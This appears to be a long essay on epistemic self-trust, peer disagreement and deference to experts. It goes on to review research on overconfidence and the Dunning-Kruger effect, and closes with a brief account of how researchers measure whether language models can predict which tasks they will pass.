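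None of these accounts settles whether Leo can run a hotel. He might learn all about his parents' flattery and be glad of it because it made him happy. His confidence would then pass Christman's test and still be far too high. Conversely, Beth's brainwashers could have made her accurately confident in her philosophical ability. Theories of autonomy are about whether an attitude belongs to the person who has it, which matters for how others should treat that person. Someone deciding how far to trust her own competence needs to ask how her history affected her evidence and her abilities.

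### Explained, discredited and damaged

Sometimes a person's history explains their confidence without giving them reason to doubt it. Nina's mother encouraged her to try things, and without that encouragement she might never have opened her own hotel. Her confidence began with her mother's support, but it now rests on ten years of running the hotel at a profit. If she learned that her mother would have encouraged her in anything, she would have no reason to think less of her ability.

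The way a person formed her opinion of her own ability discredits it when the opinion still depends on a source that would have told her the same thing whatever the truth was. Leo has never run anything, so almost all his confidence comes from his parents' praise. When he finds out that they praised everything, he should rely on the rest of his evidence, which may support only the view that he is about as good as other beginners. He shouldn't conclude that he is bad at business, because his parents would also have praised him if he were good at it. Ruth's low opinion of herself is equally discredited, since her parents would have said the same to any daughter, but this doesn't show that she is a good manager.

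An agent's upbringing can also damage the ability itself. Ruth has never negotiated with a supplier or read a set of accounts. Her parents wrongly believed that women can't run hotels, and because they acted on that belief, she can't run one now. She may be right to doubt her present skill even though the reason they gave her was false. Telling her that her upbringing was unjust, or that she should believe in herself, won't give her the skills she lacks. Leo's upbringing may have damaged his ability too, if nobody ever pointed out his mistakes and he never learned to notice them himself.

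A childhood can both give a person reason to distrust her opinion of her ability and damage the ability itself, so thinking about the past won't always show how these effects combine. Ruth could manage the hotel's restaurant for a season and go through the accounts each week with Nina. Her first results would show roughly what she can do now. Quick improvement would suggest that lack of practice had been her main problem.

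## Whether trusting oneself commits one to trusting others

When Ruth goes through the restaurant's accounts with Nina, she may think a supplier is overcharging her while Nina thinks the price is fair. Ruth could give way because Nina has run a hotel for ten years, or she could decide that she has to start trusting her own judgement some time. How much weight she owes Nina's opinion depends partly on whether trusting her own faculties commits her to trusting other people's.

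Foley (2001), in *The Importance of Intellectual Self-Trust*, says that reasonable trust in one's current opinions supplies the materials for trusting other people's opinions, and also one's own past and future ones. Zagzebski likewise holds that self-trust entails wide trust in others. Their argument is roughly this:

1. I trust my own faculties, although I can't show that they are reliable without relying on them.
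2. Other people's faculties are broadly like mine, and I took many of my opinions from other people.
3. If I trust something, consistency requires me to trust whatever is like it in the relevant ways.
4. So I must give other people's opinions some initial credit.

Foley calls someone who accepts this conclusion an epistemic universalist. If a stranger at a bus stop says the last bus has gone, a universalist believes him unless she has some reason not to. An epistemic egoist believes him only if she has evidence that he knows about the buses, and an epistemic egotist never takes anyone's word for anything.

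### Similar faculties, different reliability

The argument's weak point is its appeal to consistency, because people can have similar faculties without being equally reliable. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, argues that how often people are right about an interesting question depends on their training, how careful they are and where they have been. Ruth and Nina have much the same eyes and memory, but only Nina has years of practice at reading a balance sheet. Fricker grants that nearly everyone is reliable about dull matters, such as what is in front of them. But people seldom tell each other such things. They ask which laptop to buy or what happened at a meeting, and being human isn't enough to make someone reliable on those questions.

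A shared education gives more support, but only for trusting people with a similar background. A woman who learned chemistry at a good school may trust another former pupil of that school about chemistry, but this gives her no reason to trust a stranger. She can also trust her doctor because he went to an excellent medical school, even if she knows nothing about medicine, so that trust doesn't depend on comparing him with herself.

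Foley could reply that consistency applies to how we treat people, whatever we believe about their reliability. If I rely on my own faculties without proof, it seems unfair to demand proof from everybody else. Fricker answers that someone who crosses a rickety bridge to escape, as in Dormandy's example, can consistently refuse to cross a similar bridge later, when nothing is chasing her. People are entitled to rely on their own faculties largely because they have no choice, but they can usually choose whether to believe a stranger.

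This objection is strong for new opinions but weaker for opinions a person absorbed long ago. Ruth can't set aside everything other people taught her, including her date of birth and the meanings of words, so she can hardly avoid trusting those people.

Fricker suspects that the argument appeals to people partly because of an idea of respect. A teacher owes her pupils equal treatment, so if she punishes one for stealing from the stationery cupboard, she should punish the others who did the same. No such duty requires her to accept a chocolate today because she accepted one yesterday. If people also owe each other equal treatment as thinkers, trusting oneself but not a stranger may seem insulting. But when a stranger at a bus stop says that the bus has gone, respect for him is no reason to believe it. One can show him respect by listening and asking how he knows.

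Even if the consistency argument works, it doesn't require anyone to give way in a disagreement. Foley holds that the credit we give other people is only initial, and that a conflicting opinion of our own normally cancels it. Ruth gave Nina credit because she trusts herself. If Ruth is confident that the supplier's price is too high and Nina disagrees, then as far as Ruth can tell, Nina is wrong, and Ruth's trust in herself no longer supports trusting Nina on this point. Ruth should still defer if she has a special reason to think Nina is better placed to judge. She has one here, because Nina has been buying from suppliers for ten years.

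Zagzebski extends the argument to whole communities. She thinks a community must treat outsiders' view of it as trustworthy until it has a reason to reject that view, and she bases her remedy for shared prejudice on this. The remedy is sensible, but the similarity between outsiders' faculties and the community's own doesn't explain why it works. Outsiders can spot a community's prejudice because they didn't grow up with it, so their difference from the community makes their opinion valuable here.

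### Two friends and a restaurant bill

Foley's rule matters most when neither person has an advantage. Suppose two friends, Maya and Tom, often work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. Each has been right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Tonight Maya gets £43 and Tom gets £45. Foley's rule seems to let Maya stick to £43, since she has no special reason to think Tom is better at sums.

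Elga (2007) rejects this in *Reflection and Disagreement*. An **epistemic peer** is someone you have reason to think is as likely as you are to be right about the question. On the **equal weight view**, you should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as your own. More exactly, when you learn that someone disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking about the question, to your being right in a disagreement of this kind.

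Maya can calculate that probability:

- She is right and Tom is wrong: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- Tom is right and she is wrong: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- Both are wrong: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

If we ignore the small chance that two wrong answers match, the friends will disagree 19% of the time. When they do, the probability that Maya is right is 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47. Tom is equally likely to be right, and there is about a 5% chance that both are wrong. Maya's confidence should therefore fall from 0.9 to about 0.47. If Tom had also got £43, it should have risen to at least 0.98.

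Elga says the view also covers people who are better or worse judges than oneself. If Tom were right 95% of the time, the same calculation would give Maya's answer a probability of about 0.31 and his about 0.66. The details of the disagreement matter too. If the whole bill came to £200 and Tom said each person owed £450, Maya could stay confident, because even before doing the sum she would have expected anyone who gave an impossible answer to be the one who was mistaken.

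Elga supports the view by pointing out what happens if people favour themselves. Suppose Maya and Tom compare answers on a hundred bills and disagree about 19 of them. If Maya treated every disagreement as Tom's mistake, she would conclude that she is much better at arithmetic than he is, even though nobody had checked who was right. She would be bootstrapping, as Roxanne did with her fuel gauge.

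The equal weight view also seems to have the absurd consequence that intelligent friends should suspend judgement about almost everything interesting, since they disagree about almost all of it. Elga denies that this follows. He describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible and about many connected questions. To decide whether Beth is a good judge, Ann has to rely on her own answers to those other questions, and if those answers are right, Beth is usually wrong. So Ann never had reason to count Beth as a peer, and she needn't suspend judgement about abortion.

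This avoids widespread doubt, but it means that the more things people disagree with you about, the more licence you have to ignore them. Maya isn't entitled to treat 19 disagreements as evidence that Tom is bad at sums, and it isn't obvious why Ann would be entitled to treat Beth in a similar way. The best explanation is that Maya has an independent record to go by in arithmetic, while Ann has almost none in politics. That would be a reason for Ann to be unsure how good a judge either she or Beth is.

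There is also a technical problem, which Wilson raises in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*: what someone ends up believing can depend on the order in which she learns things. Suppose, for example, that two equally good doctors are 0.9 and 0.1 confident that a patient has an infection. A test then comes back positive, and a positive result is nine times as likely if the patient has the infection as it would be otherwise. If the doctors average their opinions first, they get 0.5, and the test result then raises this to 0.9. If they each update on the test first, they reach about 0.99 and 0.5, which average about 0.74. They have the same information in both cases, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

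### Treating oneself as an instrument

David Enoch thinks the equal weight view asks for something impossible. It tells Maya to treat herself as one "truthometer" among many, meaning one more instrument that gives true or false readings. But she is also the person who has to read the instruments. Justin Lee, in *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide*, explains Enoch's argument with the example of two friends who are eating a chocolate mousse and consider each other equally good judges of chocolate. The narrator thinks the mousse contains a chocolate called Guanaja, and Solomon thinks it contains one called Caraïbe. The narrator could reason as follows:

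1. I can assess Solomon's reliability only by using my own judgement.
2. So much of my evidence about him is how often he has been right, as far as I can tell.
3. As far as I can tell, he is wrong about this mousse.
4. So unless I have a particular reason to doubt myself, such as being drunk, I should now trust him less than I trust myself.

Solomon could say the same about the narrator. Enoch replies that the narrator is demoting Solomon because Solomon thinks it is Caraïbe *when it is Guanaja*, not just because their beliefs differ. That difference alone would count equally against both of them.

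Enoch is right that people have to use their own judgement, but it doesn't follow that they have to favour it. A navigator has to read all three of her ship's compasses with her own eyes, but she can decide that the one she is used to deserves no more weight than the others. Similarly, the narrator can use his own judgement to work out how often he misjudges what he tastes.

Fabienne Peter makes a related objection. She agrees that self-trust is more basic than trust in others, because people have to rely on their own faculties to assess anyone else's. But this doesn't determine how much trust each person deserves, because being entitled to rely on one's faculties without proof is not evidence that they are reliable. So the narrator can't assume that Solomon is the one who made the mistake.

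Karl Schafer tries to defend a preference for one's own judgement by imagining two lists of answers to the same hundred yes-or-no questions. Each answer on the first list is 95% likely to be right, and the second list agrees with the first on 95 of the questions. Schafer concludes that the second list is less reliable than the first. Peter objects that the second list might be perfect, with the five disagreements due to mistakes in the first. The arithmetic makes her objection stronger. If the second list were also 95% reliable, and the mistakes were unrelated, we should expect the lists to agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the questions. If the second list were perfect, we should expect them to agree on 95%. The 95 agreements are therefore evidence that the second list is more reliable than the first.

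Peter herself holds that people may have good practical reasons to rely on their faculties as long as nothing suggests those faculties are failing. She thinks such reasons can't outweigh evidence of failure, so the value Pasnau sees in self-trust doesn't entitle anyone to hold firm when a peer disagrees. Her example is a hiring panel member who ranks a candidate last and learns that an equally good judge has ranked the same candidate first. At least one of them has made a mistake, and the panel member has no independent reason to think it was the other judge. Peter allows that some disagreements matter less, for instance when two people differ slightly in confidence and the evidence permits both opinions.

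Lee considers whether Enoch could say that demoting Solomon is rational from the narrator's own point of view, even if an outsider would see no reason for it. But even from that point of view, the narrator knows that he sometimes makes mistakes and that Solomon thinks he has made one now, or he wouldn't be trying to change Solomon's mind. Lee concludes that Enoch's reasoning would work only for the very few people who don't realise these things.

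### Lewis's case for deferring to experts

In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis argues that on virtually every question, people should base their confidence almost entirely on the views of their peers and of people who know more than they do. They should give their own opinion no more weight than any one peer's. In practice, he thinks they should believe what an idealised consensus of experts would say, however convincing they find the arguments against it.

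Lewis begins with Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good judges of trees. They have discussed everything relevant to whether a particular tree is an oak, but Adam is still 0.8 confident that it is and Beatrice 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about the tree, but he knows that they are equally reliable, so he should settle on 0.6. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same, since they have no better reason than Oliver to favour one of them.

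To measure what they would gain, we can give each person a penalty equal to the square of the gap between their confidence and the truth. If the tree is an oak, Adam's penalty is 0.04 and Beatrice's is 0.36, an average of 0.20, while Oliver's is 0.16. If it isn't an oak, Adam's is 0.64 and Beatrice's is 0.16, an average of 0.40, while Oliver's is 0.36. Either way, Oliver's penalty is lower than the average of theirs.

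Lewis argues that Adam doesn't waste what he has noticed about the leaves by moving to 0.6, because his original 0.8 already takes it into account. If Adam then averaged 0.6 with 0.8, he would count the leaves twice and get 0.7, which gives his own opinion three times as much weight as Beatrice's.

People can also double-count each other's opinions. Suppose Beatrice has already moved to 0.6 when Charlie, whose own opinion is 0.4, asks what the others think. He will average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 to get 0.6, although the three original opinions average only about 0.53. Lewis therefore suggests that people keep track of how a question looks to them separately from what they believe all things considered. They should usually tell others how it looks to them, so that others can combine the opinions properly.

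Averaging fails when people have different evidence, as Lewis acknowledges with an example from Hal Finney. Two coins are tossed and both land heads. Two people each see a different coin, and each reports a probability of 1/2 that both are heads. The average is 1/2, but anyone who had seen tails would have reported 0, so both people can work out from each other's reports that the probability is 1.

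Averaging more opinions usually gives a more accurate answer. If people guess independently how many sweets are in a jar, the typical error for the average of a hundred guesses is a tenth of that for a single guess, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses. Shared mistakes limit this benefit. If a quarter of the variance in people's errors comes from a common cause, such as the jar's misleading shape, averaging can't cut the typical error by more than half, however many people guess.

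When experts know much more than the rest of us, Lewis recommends deferring to them instead of averaging their opinions with ours. He compares a layperson's opinion to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who can see the clock learns nothing more about the time from the sundial. Zagzebski holds a similar view about authority. If I reasonably judge that someone is more likely than I am to be right about a question, their answer should replace my own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them.

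Lewis expects people to reply that the experts are biased, and he asks why those people would do any better. Political bias may well distort economics, for example, but it probably affects amateur economists too, and the professionals still know more. A student who hears in an introductory course that a minimum wage must destroy jobs can assume that economists who favour a minimum wage have heard this argument.

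Lewis's view also faces the objection that it undermines itself. Brian Weatherson observes that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, and Lewis admits that only a minority of epistemologists accept views like his. He exempts rules about modesty, much as Elga did, and calls this solution inelegant.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against this kind of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), but he thinks people should defer to some institutions. Like Lewis, he would advise an amateur not to bet against the price of Google shares. If the price were wrong, thousands of skilled people could make a fortune by noticing, and their trades would correct it. Similarly, a $20 note that has apparently lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours is probably fake or glued down, because otherwise someone would have picked it up.

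But few institutions work like the stock market. In 2013 Yudkowsky concluded from reading economics blogs that Japan's central bank was creating too little money. The bank's governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, and no outsider could make money by correcting their policy, so he wasn't surprised that some bloggers might be right and the bank wrong. The bank soon began creating much more money, and the economy, which had been shrinking, grew by 2.3%.

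This example is less damaging to modesty than it seems. A short period of growth in one country is weak evidence about what caused it. Yudkowsky also notes that Nobel laureates had criticised the bank's policy, so a modest person who asked economists in general might have doubted the bank too. Scott Sumner, one of the bloggers Yudkowsky trusted, agrees with Lewis about how to act. In a passage Lewis quotes, Sumner says that an economist who became dictator should carry out the policy most economists favour, not his own.

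Another of Yudkowsky's examples is a better test. His wife had severe winter depression. A small lightbox, the usual treatment, had not helped her, but spending time in sunny Chile had. He reasoned that she needed more light, and put up 130 bright bulbs at home for about $600. He could find no study of this treatment, but he didn't take that as evidence against it, because he doubted that medical researchers had strong reasons to test it. After two winters, her depression seemed to be under control.

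Bad incentives make it more likely that a good idea has gone untried. But as an early reader of the book pointed out, Yudkowsky needs to know how likely an untried idea is to be good. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 treatments that occur to clever amateurs would work. In a well-run field, doctors might already use 18 of the 20, so only 2 of the 982 untried ideas, or 0.2%, would work. If the field were so badly run that doctors had tried none of the 1,000, only 2% would work.

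But that may be enough to justify an experiment. At 2%, spending $600 is worthwhile if success would be worth more than $30,000, as it might be to a family that would otherwise spend every winter in South America. The family could put up the bulbs while believing they probably won't help. Lewis could accept this, since his argument is about how confident people should be, and testing an idea doesn't require much confidence in it.

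Yudkowsky thinks fear of failure keeps people from making such tests. When someone was considering three months of study before applying for programming jobs, he suggested going to one interview first to see what happened. He advises people to bet on anything they will be able to check, because this exposes both overconfidence and underconfidence.

He also suspects that many people think only those of high enough status are entitled to be confident. They hear "the central bank has made a mistake" as a claim to outrank central bankers, and they resent it. Their resentment has no bearing on whether the bank is wrong. Lewis says his own complaint isn't about status. He objects to people who are very confident about a famous problem, have a shaky grasp of the basics, and repeat points that specialists have already discussed better.

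### What they disagree about

Lewis and Yudkowsky have different impressions of how common overconfidence is. Yudkowsky says that about 90% of the advice on confidence he gives in person is to have more of it. Lewis thinks that people in the same circles are far too ready to announce that they have solved problems outside their field. Both impressions could be accurate, because neither people who ask for career advice nor people who publish bold theories are a typical sample.

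They also disagree about whether people can pick the cases in which they know better than the experts. Lewis compares even the best contrarians to venture capitalists, whose bets succeed more often than chance would predict but still mostly fail. Yudkowsky's own record is mixed. By his account, he endorsed a mistaken theory of obesity and lost money to a friend by underestimating how fast AI would improve. His successes are hard to interpret. He grants that governments are most likely to adopt the most conventional of his proposals, so if those work, we learn little about the rest. Someone would have to record all his disagreements with experts before the outcomes are known, then check how each turned out, to find out whether he can pick his cases.

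But deferring to experts also requires some judgement about whom to trust. Lewis suggests that in the early 1940s, experts on explosives would generally have denied that anyone was about to build a vastly more powerful bomb, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have disagreed. A modest person would have had to decide which group to believe, and Lewis admits that such decisions can become so complicated that modesty loses much of its advantage. At that point, the modest person is asking Yudkowsky's question about who is in a position to get the answer right.

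Lewis's rule is the better guide to what to believe about questions that many able people have studied, because neither he nor Yudkowsky gives good evidence that people can reliably spot exceptions to it. Yudkowsky gives better advice about what to try, at least when failure would have minor consequences and harm nobody else.

### Thinking for oneself and thinking with others

Levy (2023) argues in *Against Intellectual Autonomy* that even a moderate ideal of thinking for oneself does harm. Philosophers who defend intellectual autonomy usually say that it includes relying on other people when appropriate. Levy replies that the name is then misleading. He imagines a planet where philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down" and explain that it usually means listening respectfully. The name would still encourage people to heckle. He thinks that praising autonomy likewise supports conspiracy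 theorists who tell people to do their own research. Their critics tend to mock them for not really having done any research, without asking whether they should have tried.

Levy would replace the ideal of autonomy with "intellectual interdependence", a term he takes from Heather Battaly. It means being disposed to consult other people and think with them, which includes judging who is competent and whether what they say is plausible. Battaly thinks people need autonomy as well. Her example is someone convinced that there is, or isn't, intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. Nobody can reliably answer the question yet, so deferring to someone else's answer would be no better, and the fault seems to be too much autonomy. Levy answers that a layperson could learn only from experts that the question is still open, so the person's mistake was failing to consult them.

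Robert Roberts and Jay Wood have tried to show that people can depend on others and still govern themselves. On their account, a person makes a tradition her own by understanding it deeply, as some Catholics understand Catholic teaching well enough to apply it in new ways. Levy objects that hardly anyone understands more than a few subjects this well, and that a person who understands a subject this well no longer needs to rely on others about it. The account therefore doesn't help a patient who has to decide whether to believe her doctor.

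The best argument for autonomy is that groups, like Daoust's jury, need members who judge for themselves. Levy concedes that people who see themselves as thinking with others might be too easily intimidated into silence, but replies that dissent is useful mainly when institutions such as peer review give it a productive form, and that dissenting in this way is also thinking together. He may be right about how a group should handle dissent, but somebody must first look at the evidence and reach an unpopular conclusion. Lewis's advice to keep two figures is more helpful here, because it lets a juror tell the others honestly how the evidence looks to her and still give their opinions full weight when she decides what to believe.

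Battaly also suggests that a person surrounded by deceivers might do best to rely only on herself. Levy answers that she would avoid some falsehoods but learn few truths, and that she would need other people even to discover that she was among deceivers. The Victorian doctor's wife is in a similar position, although nobody is lying to her. Other physicians would only repeat her diagnosis. But if she met other women with the same diagnosis and found them sane, those women would have given her a good reason to doubt it.

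## How accurately people and language models judge their own competence

If people usually knew how good they were, most of the disagreements above would matter little in practice. The surgeon could rely on her sense of her own skill to decide whether to call a colleague. For decades, psychologists have measured how well people know their own abilities, and computer scientists now run similar tests on language models, the programs behind AI chatbots and coding assistants. The results depend heavily on exactly what the researchers ask.

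### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), point out that psychologists had used one word for three different mistakes:

- **Overestimation** is thinking that you perform better than you do. A student who gets three quiz questions right and thinks she got five has overestimated her score.
- **Overplacement** is wrongly thinking that you are better than other people.
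- **Overprecision** is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, the range is usually too narrow. In studies of this kind, such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

Researchers often assumed that these mistakes had a single cause. To find out, Moore and Healy gave 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. There were six topics, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each. Before and after every quiz, the students said how probable they thought each score from 0 to 10 was, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned more money for more accurate probabilities. These were the averages just after they had taken the quizzes:

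| Quiz | Actual score | Estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

The last column adjusts for any real difference between the student and the other participant. On hard quizzes, students overestimated their scores but wrongly thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores and wrongly thought they had done better.

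Moore and Healy explain the reversal by what people know. After a quiz, a student has a rough idea of how she did and a much rougher idea of how anyone else did. The less she knows, the closer she should stay to what she expected beforehand. Suppose she expected everyone to score 5, but the quiz is so hard that everyone scores 1. If her earlier expectation gets a weight of 1/4 when she judges her own score and 1/2 when she judges other people's, her estimates will be:

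own score = (1/4 × 5) + (3/4 × 1) = 2

others' score = (1/2 × 5) + (1/2 × 1) = 3

She overestimates her own score by one and still thinks she came last. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 9, the same weights lead her to estimate 8 for herself and 7 for the others, so she underestimates her score but thinks she won.

This explanation doesn't require vanity, and the students showed little. Before the quizzes, they expected to score 5.36 on average and expected the same of the other participant. Vanity may play a larger part in judgements about things people care about more than trivia. But the same reversal appears outside the laboratory. Learner drivers tend to think they are worse than average, while experienced drivers tend to think they are better. Smokers overestimate their risk of getting lung cancer but think it is lower than other smokers' risk.

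A surgeon learning a difficult operation may believe that she is the weakest in her department and still expect too many of her operations to succeed. Her patients need to know the risk, and her modesty about her rank doesn't mean that she estimates it accurately.

Overprecision didn't reverse. Students claimed about 90% confidence in their ranges, but the ranges contained the true score 73% of the time and were too narrow on quizzes of every difficulty. Knowledge improved the ranges considerably, from 55% correct before students had seen a quiz to 86% just after they took it. Students whose estimates of their own scores were furthest off also tended to give wider ranges, so they had some idea of when they were unsure. Moore and Healy's theory doesn't explain why people are too sure in the first place.

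### Kruger and Dunning's experiments

The best-known claim about self-assessment is that the least competent people overrate themselves most. It comes from four experiments with Cornell University students, reported in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999). The students took a test and then estimated what percentage of their fellow students they had outscored.

Kruger and Dunning first asked 65 students to rate how funny 30 jokes were, and scored the students by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. On average, the lowest-scoring quarter did better than 12% of the students but put themselves ahead of 58%. Humour is partly a matter of taste, so the next experiments used tests with definite answers. On 20 logic questions, the bottom quarter of 45 students got 9.6 right on average and thought they had got 14.2. On 20 grammar questions, the bottom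 quarter of 84 students got 9.2 right on average and thought they had got 12.9.

Kruger and Dunning argue that people often need the same skill to do a task and to judge whether they have done it well. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write ungrammatical sentences and see nothing wrong with them. A pilot short of oxygen has a similar problem, but her judgment recovers when she descends.

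If this is right, people who are bad at grammar should also have trouble judging other people's grammar. Several weeks later, Kruger and Dunning asked students from the top and bottom quarters to mark five classmates' tests. The top students' marks had a correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, and the bottom students' marks 0.37. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The bottom students saw several tests better than their own, but they didn't lower their opinion of themselves.

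The last experiment tested whether teaching people a skill would change how they judged their own ability at it. In it, 140 students attempted ten versions of a well-known logic puzzle. In one version, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the student must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other." The right answer is A and 4, but many people choose A and 7. Students in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 of the ten puzzles on average but thought they had solved 5.5.

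A random half of the students then took a lesson of about ten minutes in solving such puzzles, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then reviewed their own answers. Among the students in the bottom quarter, those who had taken the lesson correctly judged 9.3 of their ten answers as right or wrong, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't. They also lowered their estimate of their original score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

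Kruger and Dunning don't expect unskilled people to be unaware of their incompetence at every skill. A bad golfer may know how to play a shot, and she can see where the ball lands, so she can tell when she has played badly. A surgical trainee can see some of her mistakes, such as a leaking stitch, but if she judges poorly which patients need an operation, she may review those decisions and approve of them all.

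### The statistical objection

Critics reply that much of this pattern would appear even if everybody knew themselves equally well. Self-ratings are only loosely connected with test scores, so people with extreme scores will tend to give less extreme ratings. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Most people also rate themselves above average, whatever their ability. Suppose that everyone's self-rating follows the same rule, apart from random error:

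self-rating = 65 + 0.2 × (actual percentile − 50)

The bottom quarter are at the 12.5th percentile on average, so they rate themselves at 57.5, which is 45 points too high. The top quarter are at 87.5 and rate themselves at 72.5, which is 15 points too low. These invented figures are close to the result of the joke experiment, although the rule gives everyone the same insight into their ability. Regression together with a general tendency to rate oneself highly makes the bottom quarter's errors much larger than the top quarter's. Kruger and Dunning had argued from this kind of imbalance, which was nearly fourfold in their results, that regression couldn't be the full explanation.

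Percentiles also make errors in self-assessment look larger. Scientific American notes that the most striking results come from asking students to compare themselves with their peers rather than estimate their own scores. On the logic test, the bottom quarter overestimated their rank by 50 percentile points but their scores by 4.6 questions out of 20, or 23 percentage points.

If less able people have less insight into their own ability, actual and self-rated ability should correlate more strongly among abler people, according to *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025). Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for this kind of difference by comparing 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test results, and found that people were equally inaccurate at every level. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) argues that this result probably comes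 from the way they recoded the self-ratings. The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* reports a further study, in *Psychological Review*, that attributes the classic Dunning-Kruger pattern to flawed statistical analysis.

The largest test of the original tasks supports part of Kruger and Dunning's explanation. *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021) repeated the grammar and logic experiments with about 4,000 people each. It modelled how a rational person would estimate her own score, including the errors she would still make, and compared two versions of the model. The results better fit the version in which low scorers are worse at telling whether their answers are right.

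The statistical objection also can't explain the training experiment, because Kruger and Dunning randomly chose who took the lesson. But that experiment used only one kind of puzzle, which most people either know how to solve or don't. It is good evidence that learning a rule helps people spot where they broke it, but much weaker evidence about a broad skill like surgery, which can't be taught in ten minutes. The safest conclusion is that low performers are somewhat worse at recognising their mistakes, at least in grammar and logic, and that the famous graphs greatly exaggerate the difference.

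### How closely self-ratings follow ability

Even people who don't overrate themselves on average may have little idea how their abilities compare with other people's. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 earlier reviews that compared self-ratings with measures such as test scores, grades and supervisors' judgements. The reviews covered many areas, including academic ability, sport and medical skills. The correlation between self-ratings and these measures averaged 0.29 across the reviews and ranged from 0.09 to 0.63.

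If ability and self-ratings both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.29 means that when we pick two people at random, the one with the higher self-rating will be the better performer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of 0.63, it would be about 72%.

Zell and Krizan found that people's self-ratings matched their performance more closely when they rated a specific ability instead of a broad one, and when the task was familiar, simple or objectively scored. In Kruger and Dunning's grammar test, students' ratings of their general grammar ability had a correlation of only 0.14 with their scores, which could easily be due to chance, but their estimates of how many questions they had just got right had a correlation of 0.54.

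Moore and Healy's students seem to have judged themselves far more accurately than this, mostly because their quizzes varied so much in difficulty. A formula based mainly on their actual scores accounted for 90% of the variation in their estimates, but a student can easily tell that she did better on a quiz with an average score of 8.9 than on one with an average of 0.7. Likewise, a surgeon may be very good at telling a simple operation from a dangerous one but poor at judging how she compares with other surgeons.

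### Competent people who doubt themselves

In Kruger and Dunning's study, the top quarter of students on a grammar test underestimated their rank. On average, they did better than 89% of students but thought they had beaten only 70%. They estimated their own scores fairly accurately, at 16.9 when they actually got 16.4, but overestimated how well others had done. This was apparently because they assumed that questions they found easy were easy for others too. After marking five classmates' tests, they raised their estimates of their own rank.

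Moore and Healy's results suggest another reason for misplaced self-doubt. On a hard task, people know about their own struggles but see little of anyone else's. A capable trainee on a difficult surgical rotation could conclude that only she finds it hard. With either kind of self-doubt, she would learn more from seeing how her colleagues do than from being told to believe in herself.

Some successful people feel like frauds and expect to be found out, which psychologists call the impostor phenomenon. Bravata and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence, Predictors, and Treatment of Impostor Syndrome*, reviewed 62 studies with 14,161 participants and found rates from 9% to 82%, depending largely on which questionnaire a study used and what score it counted as high. The questionnaires measure feelings, so a high score doesn't show that someone underestimates her ability. A surgeon could feel like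 a fraud before every operation and still predict her results accurately.

### Whether feedback helps

Moore and Healy's students learned their own exact score and the other participant's after every quiz, but their estimates of their own scores didn't improve steadily over the 18 rounds. Moore and Healy had expected this, because a student who already makes sensible use of limited information can't learn much from her last score about a new quiz of unknown difficulty.

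Detailed feedback on many judgements works better than a single quiz score. In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgements in a session and then showed them in detail how their confidence compared with their success. The participants' calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others. This feedback probably works better because people can see a pattern across many judgements, for example that they were right only 75% of the time when they felt 90% sure.

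Kruger and Dunning also ask why their students hadn't learned about their weaknesses after years of school. They suggest that people seldom criticise each other to their faces, and that failure is easy to explain away. Success usually takes skill, effort and some luck, so a person who fails can blame a lack of effort or luck rather than a lack of skill. Ordinary experience therefore often lacks the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein think skilled intuition requires.

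### Predicting which tasks a language model will pass

Computer scientists who test language models separate the ability to predict one's overall success rate from the ability to predict which tasks one will pass. Studies of people often don't separate them. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks. If it gives itself a 90% chance on every task, it is far too optimistic, and its predictions don't help its user choose which tasks to give it. If it instead gives itself 95% on the 60 tasks it will pass and 80% on the 40 it will fail, its average prediction is 89%, so it is almost as overconfident, but its user can avoid every failure by giving it only the tasks it rates above 90%.

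Researchers measure this sorting ability with a score called AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen task the model passes got a higher prediction than a randomly chosen task it fails, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

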